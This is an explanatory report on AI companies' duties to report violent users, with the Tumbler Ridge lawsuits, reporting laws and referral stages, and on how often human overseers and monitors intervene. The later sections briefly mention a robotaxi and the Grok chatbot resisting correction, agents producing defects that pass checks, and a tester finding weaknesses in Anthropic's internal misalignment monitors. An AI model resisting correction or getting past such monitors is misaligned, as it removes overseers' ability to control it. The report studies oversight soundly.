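In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff, who was away for the summer. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents before Poddar killed her in October.

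Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, so lawyers often call it a duty to protect rather than a duty to warn.

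The court based the duty on the therapist's special relationship with the patient, which is one of the exceptions to the rule that people have no duty to rescue others. The campus police had known about the threat and had briefly detained Poddar, but the court ruled that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. Tarasoff's parents later settled their case, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

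American states have since taken different approaches. California's legislature narrowed the duty to cases in which a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist there can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) to foreseeable victims whom the patient never named as targets. The Texas Supreme Court refused to create a duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), partly because the state's confidentiality law let therapists report a threat to the police but not to the victim.

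### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and injured 27, then killed herself. According to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, OpenAI said it had disabled her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over "violent" activity, discovered a second account after the attack, and only then alerted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that the company had decided in 2025 that her activity did not meet its standard for a report, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the company not alerting the police.

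The province of British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman on September 21. Their case is the 38th about Tumbler Ridge in the San Francisco court, after seven by families in April and thirty more in early September, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused. Its lawyers wrote, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

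The complaint contains eight claims, including that OpenAI failed to warn the police, supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned, designed ChatGPT defectively, and carelessly carried out a public promise to detect and refer threats. The province wants to recover public spending on policing, health care and a new school. It drafted these allegations without the chat records, which it says OpenAI refused to hand over, and plans to amend the complaint when it gets them.

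OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and much of the evidence are. The attorney general replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report. Lee points out in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes such a duty, and that the province's law sharply limits what relatives can recover when a child is killed. The choice of court could therefore greatly affect the families, especially if it also settles which country's law applies.

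OpenAI also denies that it owed the duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It added that, by its own count, ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT assisted the user, but they help much less in defending its failure to call the police, because its software had detected a problem each time it refused.

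IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved to dismiss a lawsuit over a school shooting, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret. Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026) reports that only tactical advice, instructions for making weapons and some identifying details may stay sealed. The ruling concerned access to records, and the court has made no finding on whether OpenAI owed a duty, broke it, or could have prevented the deaths.

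A court in Florida is considering the same argument in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### How far a chatbot company resembles a therapist

If California law governs the Tumbler Ridge cases, the court will apply the two-step test that the state's Supreme Court set out in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The claimants must first establish a special relationship or another exception to the no-rescue rule. If they do, the court can still limit the duty for policy reasons.

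OpenAI has the stronger argument on the *relationship*. A therapist takes on a particular patient and can change the treatment or try to have the patient admitted to hospital, whereas a chatbot company accepts almost anyone and can do little more than refuse requests, restrict accounts or ban users. The company does have a fuller record of its conversations than most therapists do. Its argument also weakens once employees single out an account and discuss calling the police, but the campus police in *Tarasoff* went further than that and still owed no duty.

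The company differs from those officers in that its own product was the other party to the conversation, and this difference may matter more than the company's similarity to a therapist. If the claimants can prove that ChatGPT encouraged or equipped the attacker, they may be able to rely on the ordinary duty not to create a risk, and would then have less need of *Tarasoff*.

A duty that covers dangers a company should have noticed would be hard to apply to AI companies. Courts can compare a therapist's judgement with that of other therapists, but the people who review chats for AI companies have no licence and no settled professional standard, so a court would have nothing firm to compare them with. Justice Mosk, who wrote separately in *Tarasoff*, wanted to limit the therapist's duty to cases in which the therapist had actually predicted violence. That limit suits a chatbot company better,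 but a court would still have to decide whose prediction counts if reviewers saw a credible threat and their managers disagreed, as British Columbia alleges happened.

Even therapists predict violence poorly, as the *Tarasoff* majority accepted. Chat reviewers have a harder task in some ways, because they can't see the user's face or medical history, and the text may be a crime novel, a game or a bad joke. Companies can compensate a little by looking at months of messages together. But attackers are very rare, and among 100 million users, a check that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would still flag 100,000 harmless people.

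The California rule also requires an identifiable victim, but people who plan mass shootings may name only a place, or no target at all. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. A California therapist who had heard the same things as ChatGPT might therefore have had no duty to warn either, depending on what the unsealed conversations contain. Washington's broader rule would better suit threats without an identifiable victim.

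At most, the analogy supports a duty to act once a trained person at the company has read a conversation and concluded that somebody is in serious danger. It gives little support to a duty to find every such conversation.

### What companies do now

OpenAI's published threshold is still an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but it now applies the test more loosely. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and that a user can meet the threshold without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the minister then asked the company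 to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

Software finds most of the material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the company's tools, with people reviewing some of the results. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI gives suicidal users a helpline number and does not automatically call the police, but it sends threats against others to human reviewers, who may call the police.

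*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the timing of Anthropic's two known referrals in 2026. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a newspaper he had been joking, and as of September 4 police had not arrested him.

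In October a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that monitoring software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the police. She now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she had been using Claude as a diary.

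Neither case shows whether a referral prevented violence, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The August case shows how slow the process can be. The call to the police came more than three days after a message that named a weapon and a victim, even though the victim was the head of the company.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose conversations when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to any person. Brinsa complains that the company publishes no threshold for using that permission and doesn't say who decides. He also summarises a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who studied the public documents of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta and questioned the companies' chatbots. Baidu's chatbot told them that threats of violence automatically go to human moderators, but the service's English-language terms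 say that Baidu may review content and has no obligation to do so. Users and legislators should look at the terms, since a chatbot's account of its maker's procedures may be invented.

When another company downloads Meta's Llama model and builds a chatbot on it, Meta may never see the conversations. A reporting duty therefore has to fall on whoever runs the service and can read the messages, which will often be the deployer.

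A company that publishes a policy also risks being held liable for breaking it, as with any voluntary undertaking. One of British Columbia's eight claims depends on such an undertaking, and the province would probably have to show that somebody relied on OpenAI's promise. Companies that publish nothing now avoid this risk, and a legal duty to publish would remove that advantage.

### Prosecutors' demands and proposed laws

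On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots and gun violence. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. If a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, the prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo by calling the conversation role play. They also asked companies to publish and audit their firearm policies. The prosecutors requested meetings, but their letters have no legal force.

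Most of the legislative proposals address the chatbot's conduct. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general is pushing for heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to create a duty of care towards children, backed by safety tests with public results. Such a duty could make chatbots less likely to encourage violence, but it would not establish when a company should call the police.

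After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's justice minister said the government would regulate AI if OpenAI did not make changes, according to Geist. British Columbia's attorney general has since proposed amending the Criminal Code to hold people responsible for what AI does, according to Sharma. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, criticises proposals that only restrict who can use chatbots, because they do not specify what a company must do after it detects alarming behaviour.

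### Duties to report without a duty to search

Legislators have already written reporting duties for online companies without requiring the companies to search for anything to report. The table compares these duties with the therapist's duty and the companion-chatbot laws.

| Rule | Trigger | Who gets the notice | Must the company or therapist look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rule for therapists | A patient communicates a serious threat against an identifiable victim | The victim and the police | No, but the therapist is already listening |
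| 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Actual knowledge of apparent child abuse material | A national clearinghouse | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | No |
| Companion-chatbot laws | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | The user | In effect, yes |

Under section 2258A, an American online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones. The section expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material. It applies to companies that offer the public electronic communication, storage or processing, which probably includes hosted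 chatbots. OpenAI sent the center about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025.

One reason to leave out a duty to search is constitutional. If a statute forced companies to search private messages, a court could treat the companies as government agents, and evidence they found without a warrant might then be unusable. A law that made AI companies scan every conversation for threats would run the same risk.

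The section works partly because its subject is unusually clear. Software can match a known image very reliably, and possessing the image is itself a crime, whereas a sentence about killing someone usually needs interpretation. Congress recognised this difference in the section, which requires providers to report apparent offences that have happened but only allows them to report signs that one is planned or imminent.

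A separate American statute, the Stored Communications Act, limits voluntary reports. Where it applies, a provider may give the police the contents of a user's messages without legal process if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI relied on this act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed. If the act covers chatbots, a company could break it by reporting every vaguely disturbing conversation, so companies have a legal reason to report only urgent threats. A new duty to report less urgent threats would need a matching exception in the act.

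The EU's Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned if it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If it can't tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities of the country where it is established, or Europol. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity. Both articles have applied generally since February 17, 2024.

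Article 18 covers a chatbot only if the service counts as hosting, which means storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A social network that lets people post chatbot conversations hosts those posts. A chatbot that saves a user's messages in a history arguably hosts them too, although it also writes half of the conversation, and the Act's drafters did not have that kind of service in mind. The argument is weak for a chatbot that keeps nothing after replying. Designating a chatbot's search function as a very large search engine would bring other duties but would not settle whether the chatbot is a host. If saved chats do count as hosting, a company in OpenAI's position in June 2025 could have had a duty in Europe to report a suspicion, even without the imminent threat that its own policy required.

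Like liability based on actual knowledge, duties to report dangerous users can give companies a reason not to look for them. This danger is limited for AI companies because they already monitor conversations to enforce their own rules, but it would grow if each human review added to their risk of being sued.

### Crisis referrals in the companion-chatbot laws

The companion-chatbot laws of twelve American states address the risk that users will harm themselves. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is typical. It bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicidal content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Users injured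 by a violation can sue.

A "referral" here means that the software shows the user a phone number. Unlike a referral to the police, it doesn't reveal the user's identity to anyone outside the company. The law does require some monitoring, because the operator has to be able to recognise suicidal messages, but software can do this without an employee reading anything. This is a sensible compromise for suicide, but it does little to protect a colleague whom the user intends to shoot.

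None of these laws requires the chatbot to end the conversation. Ending it late at night could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and he could open another chatbot. But a chatbot that displays a hotline number and then keeps agreeing with him may do more harm than one that stops. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to continue the conversation but keep offering human help and give no information about suicide methods.

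### Lives saved and harm done

The case for reporting is that a call takes little effort, an attack can kill many people, and the company may be the only party that has seen the plan. Altman's apology and OpenAI's new criteria suggest that the company now thinks the June 2025 decision was wrong, although neither is an admission that it owed a legal duty.

It is less certain what the police could have done. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did call the police, who questioned Poddar and released him. The value of a report depends on whether officers can find the person, have grounds to act, and can remove a weapon or arrange treatment.

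Reports also hurt people. A harmless user may face armed officers, an arrest or a criminal record. In the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the United States, roughly one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. Somebody could also send the police to another person's home by typing threats into that person's account. Users who want help with violent thoughts may stop asking for it, including the few who are dangerous.

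There is some evidence of this last effect with therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated in 2014 that laws obliging therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients hid their intentions or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of a different setting, and other changes in those states may explain part of the result. Still, legislators should not assume that compulsory reporting saves lives.

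The rule for acting on a single call can make the trade-off explicit. Let $p$ be the probability that the user will attack, $C$ the harm a police visit does to a harmless user, $L$ the harm of an attack, and $r$ the chance that a report prevents it. Reporting does more good than harm when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + rL}.$$

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a report prevents one planned attack in ten. The threshold for reporting is then $1/101$, or about 1%. Of 1,000 users reported at that level of risk, about 990 would be harmless and ten would be planning an attack, of which the police would stop one. People will disagree about whether preventing one attack is worth 990 needless visits. These figures are invented, but they show that gentler visits and more effective police responses can matter as much as better detection. The formula also leaves out users who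 stop seeking help, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

Geist would put transparency ahead of a duty to report to the police. If companies published their thresholds for referring users and the number of referrals they make, outsiders could see whether they report too much or too little, without seeing anyone's messages. Transparency wouldn't help a potential victim in immediate danger, so it works better alongside a narrow reporting duty than in place of one.

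### From a crisis message to a referral

Since most alarming messages come from people who will never hurt anybody, the response should grow more intrusive only as the evidence does.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis message | One message suggesting suicidal or violent intent | Software | Offer a crisis line and refuse practical help with the harm |
| Restricted mode | Violent intent together with a weapon, a target, preparations or repeated messages | Software | Keep the restrictions on and send the conversation for review |
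| Human review | Enough context to judge whether the user may mean it | Trained reviewer, with a clinician for difficult cases | Close the case, offer further help or recommend a referral |
| Referral | Specific facts supporting a good-faith belief that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury | Named senior decision-maker | Send the relevant messages to the police or a crisis team |

Suppose a user writes, "I could kill my boss." The chatbot might ask what happened and mention a crisis line. If he adds that he has bought a gun and knows when she leaves the office, the conversation goes to a reviewer, even if he then says he is writing a novel. The reviewer reads the earlier messages to check. Forty pages of chapters and character notes would support his claim, but a question about the boss's real address would undermine it. The case could be reported to the police even if he never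 gave a date, because OpenAI has found it too rigid to require a target, means and timing.

Reviewers need deadlines that also apply at night and on weekends. When a message names both a weapon and a victim, an hour is a reasonable target for the first human decision. Anyone who rejects a reviewer's recommendation should record why, and a second senior person with no responsibility for sales or publicity should check the case the same day. Even if the decision is wrong, this rule would leave evidence of who knew what, which the Tumbler Ridge claimants are now trying to obtain through a court.

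A company should never close a case just because it has banned the account. After a ban, the company can no longer see what the user is doing, but the danger remains, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account. When a company bans somebody for violent content, a reviewer should decide at the same time whether to refer the user to the police, and the company should check for new accounts.

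The referral should contain the relevant messages, what the company knows about the user's location, and any reasons to doubt the threat, including signs that the user was joking or writing fiction. If a mental health crisis team is available and there is no sign of a weapon, the team is often a better recipient than the police. The company needs a contact in each country where it has many users, with a fallback like the one in Article 18. Police should tell the company afterwards whether the threat was real, so that its reviewers can learn how often they are wrong. Once it is safe, the company should tell the user what it disclosed.

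An emergency call can skip most of these stages. When a caller tells the ambulance service that he is going to kill his bleeding brother, a dispatcher hears the threat, has the address, and can call the police while the caller is still on the line. The ambulance crew also needs to know about the threat before it arrives.

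## Whether monitors and human overseers intervene in practice

An ambulance service can have alarms, a stop control and a trained supervisor on every shift, but a faulty ranking may keep running because nobody acts. It is hard to measure how often this happens because incident databases mostly collect failures, and experiments put small groups of people in artificial situations. Usage data show when people interrupted a system but not when they should have.

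### What incident reports show

The largest study, by Perez, used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses in which an AI system played a necessary part. Its May 2026 version listed 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classify the other 1,400. After he excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

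Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these 1,213 cases (80%). Among the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, agencies or governments ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and a built-in technical stop worked in only 32.

These figures depend on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. The study does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. But it does count Uber's suspension of its test cars after one of them killed Elaine Herzberg. The two cases look alike, so the line between a stop and no stop is less clear than the percentages make it seem.

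Perez also had the coders judge whether someone could have stopped the system. They found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had a usable means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126, but the balance varied greatly:

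| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from false or damaging information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The overall result is a poor guide to a faulty ambulance ranking, because that fault causes physical harm. The row for physical harm suggests that the service should worry at least as much about whether it can detect and stop the fault as about who may order it stopped.

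Agents were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simpler systems. The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm, but he can't tell whether it arises because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

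### How well the incident study holds up

The two models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

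A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The three results were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. On what stopped the system, 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.46 imply that chance would have produced about 63% agreement, because most incidents had no stop and two coders who were guessing would often both say so. The coders clearly did better than chance, but their judgements about feasibility are not very reliable. There is no agreement figure for the division into missing authority and missing technology.

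Perez also re-examined 24 cases on which both models had agreed and changed five of them, which shows that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake. He deliberately picked difficult and serious cases, so five in 24 is not an estimate of the error rate across all the data.

Despite these problems, the 80% figure still describes the database fairly well. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. Where the two codings differed and no other rule settled it, Perez chose the answer less favourable to his argument. The other answer would raise the overall figure to 86%.

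The finding about missing authority is more fragile because it depends partly on a coding rule for deepfakes and other AI-generated content that people spread through platforms. Under this rule, coders classified these cases as lacking legal authority, on the ground that the main thing missing is a duty to remove the content, with a remedy that works across borders. They could as easily have classified the cases as lacking technology, on the ground that nobody can screen such content reliably. If Perez reclassifies the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement as lacking technology, the share lacking authority falls from 80% to 68%.

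That test is too weak, since the rule appears in both coders' reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If technology were the missing element in all 249, authority would be the missing element in only 257 of 632 cases, or 41%. Excluding the 249 gives 257 of 383, or 67%. The 41% is an extreme figure, because the coders might have reached the same answer in many of these cases without the rule. Even so, the claim that authority is usually the missing element depends on how deepfakes are classified. This objection applies less to the opposite result for physical harms and agents, but that result rests on 64 and 35 incidents, and on classifications with even lower agreement between the models.

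Selection is a bigger problem for estimating how often overseers succeed. Suppose 1,000 faults occur, staff quietly stop 700 before anybody is hurt, and the other 300 enter the database. If someone stops 60 of those 300, the success rate in the database is 20%, although the true rate is 76%. The database accepts near misses, but few people report a fault that a supervisor fixed in time. Perez's study is therefore useful for identifying what was missing when things went wrong, but provides little evidence of how often overseers fail.

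### How often people catch a wrong output

In an experiment, researchers know where the errors are, so they can count the ones overseers catch as well as the ones they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent as it wrote six short Python functions. Two functions were correct, two contained errors that made the visible checks fail, and two had silent defects, which passed the checks but broke a requirement in the task description. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

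They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from an overseer saying she is confident.

Skill at the underlying task seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the ambulance service, this is a reason to choose nurses, rather than staff skilled only with the software, to review the rankings.

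Participants also fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. Between the halves, they saw how their first three functions performed in fuller tests. This feedback may have helped, but so may practice. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. That doesn't prove that more time leads to better oversight, because repairing a defect also takes time.

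A recent failure may make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are very small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

A nurse reviewing emergency calls has more reason to concentrate than someone doing a laboratory task in Python, where little is at stake, but she also has less time and far more cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that organisations use an AI system only if it is very good, so overseers rarely see an error and find it hard to spot one. This difficulty applies in both settings.

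#### Workload, time pressure and explanations

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the systems to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. On 1,000 emergency calls a day, that difference would mean 96 extra reviews, or eight hours of work if each review took five minutes. A service that compares only accuracy when buying a system could badly underestimate the staff it needs.

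The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been right several times in a row. Interviews can't show how many more errors go unnoticed as a result.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found no significant evidence that explanations from the AI system improved the performance of people and AI together, relative to the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that combining them helped when people outperformed the AI and made results worse when the AI outperformed people.

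An overseer can therefore do harm by overruling correct outputs. Suppose the nurses correct eight of the nine dangerous rankings flagged each day, but also wrongly change a tenth of the 50 or so acceptable ones. They would fix eight rankings and spoil five. To judge whether that is worthwhile, the service would have to count both and consider how serious each kind of error is.

#### How quickly people take over

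Most measurements of takeover speed come from driving. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation and found an average time of just under three seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or other device. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which supports regular drills. But a driver can see the road, while a dispatcher who takes over from the ranking has to work out how ill every waiting patient is, so we can infer little from the driving average about how long the dispatcher's changeover will take.

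Speed is also useless if the overseer doesn't notice the problem or trusts the machine anyway. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia, in which the pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. He also describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot instead of using a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

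### How often users interrupt agents

Many deployed agents depend on human overseers. In a survey of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users tire of these requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that routine approval provides no oversight.

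Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users who have had around ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes them as not intervening much more often. Both are fair descriptions of a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%. But the rise could occur without anyone watching more closely, because a user who approves every step can reject a bad one without interrupting, whereas a user who has switched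 approvals off has to interrupt to stop it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, 32% were to add technical context or correct the agent, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic's figures don't separate these or include the times a user should have interrupted and didn't.

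A falling rate of intervention can be a good sign. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A law or contract that required a minimum number of interventions would penalise that improvement.

The company also looked at nearly a million actions by agents built by its customers. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%), which are the hardest to check, than for the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules. It also couldn't see any review that customers carried out later.

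Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but an agent that is confidently wrong will carry on, as happened with the silent defects in the coding experiment.

### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

AI companies also have to oversee the agents that their own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes internal monitoring that combines automated review of actions already taken with controls that block some actions before they happen. About half of the text that its internal agents handled reached an automated monitor at some point, and around 50 agent runs a week went to researchers for manual review.

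METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

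METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, without testing the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had tested the monitors directly, spending three weeks trying to get past them, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. An outsider learns much more from a direct test like this than from the number of runs that researchers read each week.

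### Blame for failures that overseers could not prevent

If people miss many errors even when they are trying to find them, a law that requires human oversight may mainly create more "liability sinks" like the Uber safety driver. Htin gives the example of social workers who use software to assess families. They can be blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is hurt, or for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. He argues that a regulator who requires a task nobody can reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty.

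The organisation may benefit from this arrangement. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who argues that oversight rules let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. They also note that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person can take those rights away from the people affected. With agents, the overseer often has two roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a user who must both prevent harm and authorise important actions. If she authorises an action after barely reading the request, her authorisation later becomes evidence against her.

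Even an excellent overseer is open to blame. Suppose one nurse reviews all nine dangerous rankings that the software flags each day and catches 95% of them. She will still miss about 164 a year. Eventually a patient will die after one of those misses, the record will show that she did the review, and anyone who judges her by that case alone will conclude that she failed.

Defenders of oversight reply that it can work if the organisation makes it possible. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), most theories of moral responsibility hold a person responsible only if they had a causal connection to the event, knew enough about the situation, and had some freedom to decide. An organisation can largely create these conditions by giving overseers authority, information and time. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need an explicit assignment and suitable training,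 and warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

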